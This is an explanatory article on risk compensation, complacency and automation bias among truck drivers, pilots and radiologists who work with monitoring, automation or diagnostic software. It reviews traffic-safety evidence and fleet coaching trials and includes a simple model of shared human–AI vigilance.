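# Risk compensation when AI systems coach drivers, pilots and clinicians

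## What is risk compensation, and how does it differ from ceasing to pay attention?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one feels better protected, which offsets part of the benefit of a safety measure. The idea comes from road safety research, where the usual example is a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. Many AI systems monitor the road, the instruments, a patient's scan or the person doing the work, rather than adding physical protection. People who know a system is monitoring alongside them may take risks they used to avoid, or they may pay less attention.

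Systems that coach truck drivers often use a camera and motion sensors in the cab. A lamp lights up after hard braking or another harsh maneuver, and a supervisor later reviews the video with the driver. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) judges that such devices can reduce risky driving when employers pair them with video coaching. A driver with one may drive more gently, but may also follow the next car more closely and count on a warning.

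*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) recounts the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. A landing-gear light had not come on, and the crew flew west at 2,000 feet on autopilot while the captain and first officer struggled to reassemble the light fitting. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The crew never noticed that they had left their altitude, although an altitude alert chimed loudly enough for the cockpit voice recorder to pick it up and a radar operator who saw the descent made an ambiguous inquiry.

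A radiologist may read a mammogram with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on the image. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalyzed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without such software. The software helped the weaker readers and hindered the better ones.

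### Three kinds of help

The truck device gives feedback on behavior. The driver still does the whole task, and the system reports how well. In-cab coaching is in the same category, as is telematics, which records how a vehicle is driven for an insurer, employer or app. The L-1011's autopilot did part of the task itself. Its nearest equivalent on the road is partial automation (SAE Level 2), which both steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. The mammogram software gives advice on a decision, as does most clinical decision support, the software that offers clinicians advice or warnings about a patient while they work.

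Coaching, automation and advice fail differently. When a coaching device misses something, the driver is still driving, and the miss matters only if the driver had come to rely on the device. When automation stops working, part of the task goes undone until somebody notices. When advice is wrong, the person receiving it may make the wrong decision as a direct result.

Real products mix these kinds of help. Wiener and Curry treated the automation of control and the automation of monitoring as separate scales, and a designer can increase either without the other. When control is automated, the person monitors the computer, and when monitoring is automated, the computer monitors the person. They placed boredom, complacency and erosion of competence at the automated end, and high workload and fatigue at the manual end, so removing the help has drawbacks too. The L-1011 had both kinds of automation,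 with an autopilot to hold the altitude and an alert to warn of departures from it.

### What changes in the person

Behavioral adaptation, the broadest term, means any change in behavior that follows a safety measure and that its designers did not intend, whether it raises or lowers risk. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, notes that researchers have mostly studied the harmful changes. The narrower terms differ in what changes and in the extent to which the person chose the change.

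| Term | Meaning | What changes | Did the person choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Taking more risk because one feels better protected | Chosen risk | Usually, though perhaps not consciously |
| Displacement | A shift of risky behavior from what is monitored to what is not | Where and how one takes risks | Usually |
| Overreliance | Depending on a system beyond what it can do, or failing to monitor it as the task requires | Attention or judgment | Sometimes |
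| Automation complacency | Checking a usually reliable system too seldom, so that one misses its failures | Attention | Seldom; it tends to creep in |
| Automation bias | Following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it | Judgment | The decision, yes; the error, no |
| Deskilling | Loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with help | Skill | No |

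If a truck driver follows the car ahead more closely because the truck has a forward-collision warning, that is risk compensation. If the truck also has a camera that detects phone use and the driver moves the phone out of its view, that is displacement. If the driver keeps the same following distance but looks up less often, that is complacency, which may leave no trace in the vehicle's data.

Overreliance overlaps with two neighboring entries in the table. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classed it as misuse of automation, which they said results in monitoring failures and biased decisions. Researchers long studied complacency and bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, which fits the case of a crew busy with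 a light fitting.

It is hard to establish whether people choose to take more risk. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave adults an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks on a laboratory measure, although they thought of the helmet only as a mount and it could not have protected them from anything in the task. One laboratory experiment is limited evidence, but it suggests that people can take more risk without thinking about protection. *Risk homeostasis* is a separate and much stronger claim. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* explains that risk compensation is a pattern in behavior, whereas homeostasis is a supposed mechanism behind it, by which people act to restore a preferred level of perceived risk.

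Attention can fall without any visible drop in effort. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had students search images of circuit boards for defects. Each image was blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, which let the experimenters record where people looked and for how long. Some students worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot appeared to have already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks, then missed five in the fourth. Of those five, people working alone found 4.2 on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people working after the robot kept moving the mouse but thought less about what it revealed.

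Skill changes more slowly. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which an investigation had cited lost flying proficiency, but people who trained pilots reported noticeable losses among copilots who had spent long periods on highly automated wide-body jets. Some crews were already switching off the autopilot to stay in practice. One training manager reported a problem closer to complacency than to lost skill. After eight or nine months on the L-1011, good first officers were passive when they returned to the less automated Boeing 707, and the airline doubled their en-route training time. An unassisted test, which measures people with the system switched off, would detect both problems, but it would take a more detailed assessment to distinguish a pilot who can no longer fly the approach well from one who has stopped checking the altimeter.

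### Measuring how much of the gain survives

The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, expressed the size of the response in a single number, the feedback parameter *f*:

actual gain = (1 + *f*) × expected gain

The expected gain is the percentage cut in crashes, deaths or some other harm that engineers would predict if people's behavior did not change. Suppose a collision warning should prevent 20% of a fleet's crashes, but the fleet records only 12% fewer. Then 12 = (1 + *f*) × 20, so 1 + *f* is 0.6 and *f* is −0.4. Changes in behavior have offset two fifths of the expected gain, but the drivers are still safer than they were. Vrolix also points out that compensation means giving back some of the added safety and need not leave anyone worse off than at the start.

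A value above zero means that people became more careful than the measure required. With *f* = 0.25, the same warning would cut crashes by 25%. Evans thought seat belts might work a little like this, because fastening one reminds the driver that crashes happen. At *f* = −1 the measure has no net effect on crashes, although Evans cautioned that a study can show only that an effect is smaller than some amount, not that it is exactly zero. Below −1 the measure does harm. With *f* = −1.5, the expected 20% drop would become a 10% rise. His clearest example was the painted crosswalk, where one large study found that drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians as in unmarked crosswalks, relative to the number of people crossing, apparently because the paint made pedestrians feel safer than the drivers' behavior justified.

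Any error in the forecast carries over into *f*. If the engineers in the fleet example had been too optimistic and the warning could have prevented at most 15% of crashes, the same 12% would give *f* = −0.2, and half of the apparent compensation would have been a forecasting error. Coaching systems are meant to change behavior, so their expected gain has to include the change the designers wanted, such as fewer phone calls at the wheel, and *f* covers only what drivers do beyond or against that change.

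Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because, he argued, it names a cause when the data show only a gap between forecast and outcome. His objection matters in practice for AI systems, because *f* can be negative even when nobody has chosen to take extra risks.

### A model of shared vigilance

Consider a person and an AI system looking for the same hazards, where it is enough for either of them to catch one. Working alone, the person misses a share *h* of the hazards. With the AI running, the person relaxes and misses a larger share, *h′*. The AI cannot detect a share *q* of all hazards, whether because they lie outside the camera's view or because nobody designed it to look for them. Of the remaining hazards it misses a share *a*. Its overall miss rate is therefore *q* + *a*(1 − *q*), which is the same as *a* + *q*(1 − *a*). If the person's misses and the AI's are independent, the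 pair misses

*h′*[*a* + *q*(1 − *a*)]

of all hazards. The pair does worse than the person alone once this exceeds *h*, which happens when *q* is greater than (*h*/*h′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

If a person misses 5% of hazards alone and 15% when working with the AI, and the AI misses 10% of the hazards it can detect, the break-even value of *q* is (0.333 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 26%. The table compares a person who stays alert with one who relaxes. Its last column treats the alert person's result as the expected gain and assumes that harm is proportional to the number of missed hazards.

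| Hazards the AI cannot detect (*q*) | Pair's misses if the person stays alert (5%) | Pair's misses if the person relaxes (15%) | Evans's *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | −0.2 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.9% | −0.5 |
| 26% | 1.7% | 5.0% | −1.0 |
| 40% | 2.3% | 6.9% | −1.7 |

Equivalently, the pair does worse than the person alone if the AI's overall miss rate, multiplied by the factor by which the person's own miss rate has grown, is above 1. Here that factor is three, so the AI does net harm if it misses more than a third of all hazards. Even if it caught every hazard it could detect (*a* = 0), it would do net harm if more than a third of hazards were of a kind it could not detect.

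The circuit-board experiment gives rough real values for the model. On average, people working alone missed 0.8 of the five defects (16%), while people working after the robot missed 1.7 (34%), about twice as many. Under the model, the robot would have had to miss about 47% of all defects before the team did worse than people alone, and it missed only five of 96. A team can therefore clearly gain even when human vigilance drops a lot, at least where the machine is good and has few blind spots, though the human miss rates here are based on only five defects.

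The model's weakest assumption is that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modeled mammogram reading and showed that the joint miss rate is the product of the two separate rates plus the covariance between the two sets of misses across cases. If the cancers that are hard for the radiologist to detect are also hard for the software, the covariance is positive and the pair misses more than the product alone. For example, in the 10% row of the table, if half the hazards are easy and half are hard, the relaxed person might miss 2% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones, while the AI misses 4% and 34%. The averages are still 15% and 19%, but the pair now misses 4.8% of hazards instead of 2.9%, which removes nearly all of its advantage over the person alone.

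In the model, people also act on every correct flag, an assumption that Strigini and colleagues dropped. In their illustrative figures, chosen to be realistic in size, readers fail to recall 14% of patients with easy cancers and 40% of those with difficult ones even when the software has marked the image correctly. Better software cannot reduce the failure rates below these levels unless the readers change as well.

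*h′* also changes as engineers improve the AI. Strigini and colleagues expected that readers might become less attentive as the software improved, but also that cancers are too rare in screening for readers to notice the improvement quickly. Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable systems are the most dangerous, because they work well enough to seem highly reliable but can still fail when the operator is unprepared. Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that drivers reach some of these systems' limits so rarely that they have little chance to learn them. People may therefore never discover how large *q* is.

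The table also leaves out false alarms, late warnings, differences in how much harm each hazard can do, and the number of hazards. Complacency raises the share of hazards that a person misses, while risk compensation, such as speeding or tailgating, raises the number that the person meets. In the 10% row, with independent misses, the pair's entire gain would disappear if the driver met about 75% more hazards because they felt protected by the system.

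## When do people give back the gain from a safety measure?

The example of better brakes goes back at least to 1938, when Gibson and Crooks wrote that a driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin. In 1949 Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some tendency to do this, but he saw no reason why accidents should always return to exactly the same number. Evans opened *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* with both passages. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of the gain drivers give back, and under what conditions.

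### Peltzman's driver

The economist Sam Peltzman gave the idea its best-known form in 1975. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that the US government made several car safety features mandatory in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual braking systems. Peltzman modeled how a completely rational driver would respond to the added protection. The driver trades off safety against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity raises the probability of death, and a safety device makes that increase smaller. A driver who carries on as before gets the whole engineering gain, but Peltzman assumed that people want more intensity when it becomes less dangerous, just as they buy more of most goods when prices fall. Vrolix points out that the model does not predict how much of the gain drivers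 will give up.

The same reasoning applies to any effort that prevents harm, such as watching the road or keeping a long gap. Suppose each unit of effort *e* costs a driver *c* in time and tedium, *r*(*e*) is the chance of a crash at that level of effort, and a crash does the driver harm *L*. A device removes a share *s* of the harm. The driver does best by minimizing

*ce* + (1 − *s*)*r*(*e*)*L*

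and so adds effort until one more unit costs as much as the harm it prevents. With the device there is less harm left to prevent, each unit of effort achieves less, and the driver stops sooner.

How much sooner depends on how effort affects the crash risk. If doubling the effort halves the risk, the best level of effort is proportional to the square root of 1 − *s*. With a device that removes 36% of the harm, the driver then cuts effort by 20%. Crashes rise by 25%, and the driver's expected harm falls by 20% instead of 36%, so Evans's *f* is about −0.44. If instead each added unit of effort removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, the driver's expected harm stays the same however good the device is, provided the driver still makes some effort, and *f* is −1. Pedestrians are worse off in both cases, because the car crashes more often and the device protects only the people inside.

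Protection can make effort more worthwhile as well as less. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes if its drivers followed closely and 80 if they kept a long gap. A warning that prevents half of all crashes at any gap cuts these figures to 50 and 40. Keeping a long gap then prevents 10 crashes instead of 20, so drivers have less reason to do it. But some warnings come too late for anyone who is following closely. If such a warning leaves the 100 crashes unchanged and cuts the 80 to 50, keeping a long gap prevents 50 crashes, and a rational driver would drop back. Economists would call effort and protection substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. Drivers have to know which kind of warning they have, though, because one who wrongly assumes that it works at any gap will follow too closely for it to help.

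Evans doubted that drivers weigh benefits and drawbacks in this way. He found it implausible that people who amble to their cars after work start weighing a few seconds saved against the risk of death once they sit down. He also could not picture a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. rather than 1:45. The model does not require conscious calculation, but drivers must have some sense of how much protection they have gained.

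### The death-rate evidence

Peltzman tested his model by projecting what US death rates would have been without regulation. His data ran from 1947 to 1972, and his projection allowed for alcohol, speed, the share of young people, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He found no sign that regulation had reduced deaths, but he did find a shift of deaths from car occupants to pedestrians and more accidents that damaged only property. His most confident conclusion, quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more cautious about behavior, calling the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

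Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's result with studies that had found that belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. He noted that Peltzman had inferred a "demand for risk" from trends in published death figures and economic variables. Crandall and Graham (1984), whose work Vrolix reviews, extended the series to 1981 and allowed for car weight, truck traffic and road type. They found some offsetting in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too little to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

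The estimates range from a complete offset to almost none, depending on which variables the analyst includes. But both reanalyses, which had more data than Peltzman, found that regulation had saved lives. National death rates are a poor measure of changes in driving, and studies that observe drivers directly are more informative.

### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde, who proposed risk homeostasis, held that people continually compare the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept. Someone who feels safer than the target speeds up or relaxes, and someone who feels less safe takes more care. The resulting accidents affect, after a delay, how dangerous people think the roads are. In this theory, a new device can lower the accident rate only until drivers adjust, and a lasting reduction requires a lower target. Wilde proposed to lower the target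 by rewarding safe acts and crash-free records and punishing unsafe acts and crashes.

Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries per head fell sharply at once, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. This is consistent with homeostasis, but equally consistent with the more modest idea that people are careful on unfamiliar roads and relax once they know them.

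If Wilde were right, *f* would be −1 for every measure that does not change the target. Evans sorted 24 comparisons of actual with expected changes in safety and found that *f* was not −1 in most of them. He also pointed to differences in risk that drivers do not even out. Deaths per distance traveled on some rural US roads were more than nine times those on urban interstates, and drivers face far more danger at intersections than between them.

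Wilde replied that his critics had chosen the wrong denominator. US road deaths per kilometer had fallen by a factor of about nine between 1927 and 1987, but deaths per head of population had shown no clear long-term trend, because people had used safer travel to travel more. Critics answered that deaths per head had dropped by about a quarter between 1966 and 1987, as the safety standards came in. A defender of the theory can say that the target level of risk must have fallen. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, summarizes the researcher Rune Elvik's objection that defenders can then explain level accident rates by an unchanged target and falling rates by a lower one. Since Wilde did not say how to measure the target separately, no accident figures could disprove his theory. Evans allowed that drivers might keep some inner feeling of risk constant, but that is not a claim about how many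 people are hurt.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes are a fairer test of compensation than most safety measures, because drivers can feel their effect and use it to go faster. They keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. In 1986 the researcher Langwieder predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl took their hypothesis from Wilde: the brakes do not change how much risk people accept, so drivers should cancel the benefit by driving less carefully. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how they randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without the brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The cabs with the brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically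 significant. Vrolix reports that their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more near-collisions. In a later year of data, these cabs also had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

In Munich, *f* was about −1 when measured by number of crashes. Evans put it somewhat higher because the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six mechanisms of compensation. One was inattentive driving that came from feeling safer, so even this classic case of risk compensation includes something that resembles complacency.

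Ordinary drivers seem to have reacted much less. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, a study for the US road safety agency, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent identical cars to 12 long-distance commuters for two months each. The anti-lock brakes worked for one month, and for the other the researchers pulled the fuse and hid every sign of the system. The drivers believed they were helping to test recording equipment. Speed, following distance, acceleration and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two months. The recordings did show the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so the method could detect some effects, but with only 12 drivers it could have missed small changes. In the agency's roadside study in Ohio, cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, though again not significantly.

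One reason may be that many drivers knew little about their brakes. In the agency's telephone survey, 18% could not say whether their own vehicle had anti-lock brakes. On a test track, researchers suddenly moved a styrofoam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers, and on dry pavement 69% of them did not brake hard enough to trigger the system or lock the wheels. Mazzae and colleagues describe an experiment in which Smiley and Rochford told drivers what the brakes could do and let half of them practice emergency stops for 30 minutes. The drivers who had practiced then drove faster on a closed course. Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars, so they are probably more like the drivers who practiced than like the commuters.

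Crash records alone would have been misleading. Evans and Gerrish (1996) found that on wet roads a car with antilock brakes was 32% less likely to run into the car ahead, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react, which could explain the increase even if drivers were no bolder. Calculating *f* from total crashes would still count the extra collisions from behind as compensation.

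### Seat belts

A seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in an accident by 40 to 50%, but it doesn't improve the car's grip or brakes, and it helps the wearer only in a crash. Drivers should compensate for belts as well if they respond to total risk, as Peltzman and Wilde supposed, but much less if they respond mainly to what they can feel while driving.

Studies of seat belt laws offer some evidence of risk compensation. Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin analyzed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. Vrolix reports that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes. William Evans and John Graham compared US states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws reduced occupant deaths by about 8%, roughly what engineers had forecast.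 But where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%. These weaker laws should have changed belt use less, so it is hard to attribute such large increases to them.

Evidence from direct observation is also mixed. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts, and those who drove first without a belt went faster once they put one on. A Dutch study repeated the test in real cars, asking people who didn't usually wear belts to buckle up. They drove faster, followed more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later, according to *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an ISHN article by one of the go-kart researchers. He regards risk compensation as real but does not think it cancels the benefits of protection. Leonard Evans cites field studies in which drivers who wore belts because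 the law required it behaved no differently from non-wearers, and a test-track study that found no systematic change in speed. He estimated *f* for belt laws at between −0.1 and 0.2.

Part of the disagreement is about who the studies observed. People who don't wear a seat belt until an experimenter asks them to may not be typical drivers. Forecasts based on the average effectiveness of belts will also overstate how many lives a law saves if the people most likely to crash are the last to buckle up. The shortfall then looks like risk compensation even when nobody has changed how they drive.

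The evidence on brakes and belts best supports the view that drivers give back part of the safety gain, and that how much they give back depends on the measure. Evans knew of no measurable response to safety changes that drivers could not see, such as reinforcing beams inside car doors. He found little response to measures that only reduce injury, and a good deal to those that change how a car performs. In one of his experiments, drivers waiting at a crossing had either a sluggish car or a quick one. The quicker car gave them an extra half second of safety margin. They used up 0.37 seconds of it by pulling out into shorter gaps, so *f* was about −0.74, but they still crossed more safely than in the sluggish car.

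### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund turned such patterns into four questions about any safety measure. Do people notice it? Does it affect them, physically or mentally? Do they have a motive to change their behavior? Are they free to change it? If the answer to any is a clear no, compensation is unlikely. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, similarly argues that a motive is necessary for adaptation but not sufficient, because drivers also need an opportunity to act on it.

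The Munich taxi drivers plausibly met all four conditions. They could feel the brakes working, the brakes made hard driving easier, faster trips earned them money, and nobody in the car controlled how they drove. Many ordinary car owners did not meet the first condition. People who wear seat belts notice them, but the belts do not change how the car drives.

Elvik added that people compensate more readily when they had already been adapting to the hazard. When engineers widen a narrow road, only drivers who had been slowing down for it have caution to give up. By the same logic, the most careful users of an AI system may have the most room to become less careful.

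Hedlund's questions are a checklist and do not yield a value of *f*. The condition about noticing may also be too strict, given Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment. The wearers knew they had helmets on, so the finding is stronger evidence against the idea that people must think about protection than against the idea that they must notice the object.

Applied to AI systems, the four questions have different answers for different kinds of help.

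| Help | Noticed? | Affects the person? | Motive to change? | Free to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision alert in a truck | Mainly when it sounds | Little, unless the driver counts on it | Saving time | Yes, unless a supervisor sees the alerts |
| Driving score | When the driver gets feedback | Through money or reputation | A better score | Yes, especially in what the score leaves out |
| Lane centering | Constantly | Strongly, as it does part of the steering | Rest, or something else to do | Yes, unless the car monitors attention |
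| Diagnostic prompt | On each case it marks | By directing the search | Finishing sooner | Partly, as nobody can see how hard a clinician looked |

A collision alert should produce little compensation on average, because it leaves the truck's handling unchanged and many drivers seldom hear it. Drivers who hear it often could learn to wait for it before braking, so they should show the largest change. When the alert also goes to a supervisor, drivers have less freedom in how they drive, and the behavior the system records should improve. Any compensation should then appear in behavior the system does not record.

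A driving score rewards or punishes behavior but gives no protection in a crash, so drivers have no physical protection to trade for riskier driving. Wilde, who proposed risk homeostasis, recommended such incentives, so even people who accept his theory should expect a score to help. The behaviors it measures should improve for as long as the score matters to the driver. Other behaviors should improve less, and could get worse if drivers shift their risk-taking to them.

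Lane centering meets all four conditions, so it should produce the largest response of these systems. The response should affect attention more than speed, because the system frees up attention, and it should grow as drivers come to trust the steering. A driver monitoring system should reduce the response by restricting what drivers can do, but only in ways its sensors can detect, so a driver could still look at the road while thinking about something else.

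Clinicians who use diagnostic prompts have little reason to take deliberate risks with a patient, but a long list of cases gives them a reason to search faster. They will therefore probably pay less attention to the parts of an image that the software hasn't marked, especially under time pressure. This effect should be weaker when they have to record their own finding before they see the prompt.

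These predictions all assume that people choose the change, at least loosely, because they gain something from it. Complacency may not be such a choice. If pilots or radiologists watch less carefully even when they have nothing to gain from it, Hedlund's question about motive is the wrong one to ask about vigilance, and rewarding people for being careful may do little to restore it.

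## Does in-cab coaching make truck drivers safer or bolder?

Trials in truck fleets largely support the prediction from Hedlund's conditions that drivers improve the behavior a supervisor can see, provided the supervisor coaches them. Evidence on whether they compensate by taking more risks elsewhere is much more limited.

### How a coaching system works

A typical unit sits on the windshield, with one lens facing the road and another facing the driver. It has an accelerometer to measure the forces of braking and cornering, and a GPS receiver for comparing the truck's speed with the posted limit. In *Effects of Behavior-Based Driver Feedback Systems on Commercial Long Haul Operator Safety*, Pradhan, Lin and colleagues describe a unit that saved a video clip whenever those forces passed 0.35 g or the truck ran more than 10 mph over the limit for at least 20 seconds. The clip covered the eight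 seconds before the trigger and the four seconds after it. A light blinked in the cab, and the clip went to the vendor's reviewers and then to the fleet's safety managers, who coached the driver by text message, by phone or in person. The vendor also monitored the managers through weekly reports on any backlog of clips.

A unit like this reacts mainly to how the truck moves, so a driver who types on a phone while holding a steady speed in a straight line triggers nothing. AI software running on the device can now recognize a phone in the driver's hand or signs of drowsiness and give a spoken warning within moments. Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching* describes several products on sale in 2026. Samsara's system turns the behaviors it detects into a score, and if it detects a drowsy driver, an AI voice agent can phone the cab and ask the driver to pull over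 and rest. It also provides a weekly video in which an avatar reviews the driver's performance. Motive's software gives each event a confidence score and sends clear cases straight to the manager's dashboard and doubtful ones to Motive's staff.

These changes matter for risk compensation. A lamp that blinks after hard braking comes too late to protect anyone, so a driver has no reason to rely on it. A drowsiness warning comes before the crash, and a tired driver might keep going because they expect the system to warn them if they get too drowsy. AI also does some of the supervisor's work. Robert Howard, president of the carrier Dohrn Transfer, told Transport Topics that drivers "get so many nudges before it lets the company know". This means drivers aren't reported for every slip, but a driver who learns how many nudges come before a report could treat them as an allowance.

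### Warning lights with and without a supervisor

NIOSH tested how warning lights and coaching each affect risky driving. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (2017) reports a trial of about two years with 315 vehicles from two companies, in local trucking and oil and gas field support. In one period, drivers had only warning lights in the cab, which reacted to harsh maneuvers. In another, they also watched videos of their own risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them. A control group had neither lights nor coaching.

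Compared with the control group, the odds of risky driving fell by 48% with coaching and lights together (95% confidence interval 18% to 67%). With lights alone, the estimated fall was 14%, but the interval ran from a 49% fall to a 43% rise, so the lights may have helped substantially, made no difference or done harm. The trial shows only that the effect of lights alone could not be distinguished from the control group's own decline, which is a weaker finding than the "no decline" that NIOSH reports in its advice to employers. The direct comparison was clearer, with adding coaching to the lights cutting the odds by a further 39%.

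*Evaluation of feedback to truck drivers to increase safe driving*, by Bell, Wirth and colleagues, gives preliminary results from seven trucking sites, apparently part of the same trial. After five months of silent recording, three sites had lights alone for six months and then lights with coaching. Two sites had the same programs in the opposite order, which helps separate the effect of coaching from any general trend over time. The other two were controls. With only two controls, a new manager or a change of routes at one of them could have shifted the comparison.

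The same preliminary results suggest one reason the lights had so little effect. Reviewers coded about 205,000 risky behaviors on video. Unfastened seat belts made up 39% of them, speeding 22%, distractions such as eating and smoking another 22%, and phone use 9%. Nearly three quarters of the behaviors, including unfastened belts, phone use, other distractions and fatigue, could not trigger the lights, which responded only to the vehicle's movement. An AI voice alert that tells the driver to put the phone down is more specific, so it might work better than the lights did.

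In-cab coaching might still need a supervisor behind it. Andrew Miller, who studied monitoring at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, told Claims Journal that the systems were not necessarily effective on their own, but that behavior changed once they came with some accountability. In his own study, a vendor put monitoring devices in an oil-field crew's pickups without the drivers' knowledge, so the first recordings captured how they drove when they thought nobody was checking. Speeding later fell by 60% and aggressive driving by half among drivers who received weekly scores and coaching. But only four drivers took part in that stage, and they had agreed to it, so the percentages are not a good guide to how a whole fleet would respond.

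Accountability also varied within the NIOSH trial. At one site, supervisors coached only 52% of the drivers who had serious events, compared with 90% to 96% at the other four. The average result therefore reflects coaching as supervisors actually delivered it, including their failure to coach some drivers. The trial did not test replacing most of these conversations with automated prompts.

### What happened when the systems came out

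Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports on a Virginia Tech study that followed seven fleets, with 116 vehicles and 354 drivers, over 3.8 million miles. Researcher Susan Soccolich presented the results at a safety conference. The team recorded ordinary driving for one month, added monitoring and coaching systems for nine months, then removed them and tracked the drivers for two more months.

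| Fleet | High-severity events during coaching | In the two months after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| A | down 64% | down 73% |
| H | down 37% | down 69% |

In both fleets, events stayed well below the starting level after the alerts stopped, assuming that the later percentages also refer to the first month. NIOSH likewise found that the decline in its trial lasted through about three months without lights or coaching. Drivers seem to have kept some of what they learned. Neither result looks like deskilling or overreliance, since events should have risen if drivers had come to depend on the alerts to catch their lapses.

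In Fleet H, the drop nearly doubled after the treatment ended, which is odd if the treatment was causing it. Perhaps the habits took time to form. But the baseline was only one month, and if that month was unusually bad, every later period would look better by comparison. Drivers could also have left during the year, or learned that the researchers were still recording. A control group would have helped rule out some of these explanations, but the published figures include none, and they cover only two of the seven fleets.

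The quality of coaching also seems to matter. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, coaching worked better when it came within a week of the event, and sporadic coaching was less effective. Fleets also had different problems to correct. Distraction, mostly eating and drinking, played a part in 15% of Fleet A's safety-critical events and 58% of Fleet H's.

### Work-zone alerts in California

A much larger trial tested alerts without coaching. McMillan, Hill and colleagues, in *Real-Time Driver Alerts to Improve CMV Safety in California Work Zones*, analyzed 228,713 visits by commercial vehicles to 4,080 work zones between April and December 2024. The drivers already used an app that sends safety alerts. In most visits, the app chimed and showed a notice 500 meters before the work zone. In the other 60,560, it collected the same data but displayed nothing (Hill, McMillan and Hacker, 2025, *Use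 of Real-Time Driver Alerts to Improve CMV Safety*).

Among vehicles traveling above 55 mph, those with an alert slowed by up to 0.5 mph more than the controls in the first ten seconds. That was about 30% more, so the control vehicles slowed by something like 1.7 mph without an alert. Notices that named the closed lane seemed to work better than a general instruction to slow down. In a survey, 82% of the 422 drivers who answered about the alerts said they slowed down for them, and 83% said they paid more attention to their surroundings. Nobody measured attention directly, and the extra slowing was small given how many drivers said they slowed down.

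The size of the effect is also unsettled. In *Use of Real-Time Driver Alerts to Improve Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety*, Hill, Moran and colleagues (2025) put the extra slowing at about 1.5 mph, using data from the same months. Hill and colleagues had extrapolated to 3 mph within a minute in an earlier presentation. At 60 mph a truck covers the 500 meters in about 19 seconds, so the ten-second window ends roughly halfway to the work zone, but the road crew's safety depends on how fast trucks are going when they pass. The analysis of crashes was still to come.

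The control group is an imperfect baseline for measuring risk compensation because its drivers used the same app and were accustomed to its alerts. If some of them had learned to wait for a chime before slowing, they would have slowed too little without one. The difference between the groups would then include both the benefit of the alert and the harm caused by its absence. Comparing both groups with drivers who had never used the app would separate these effects.

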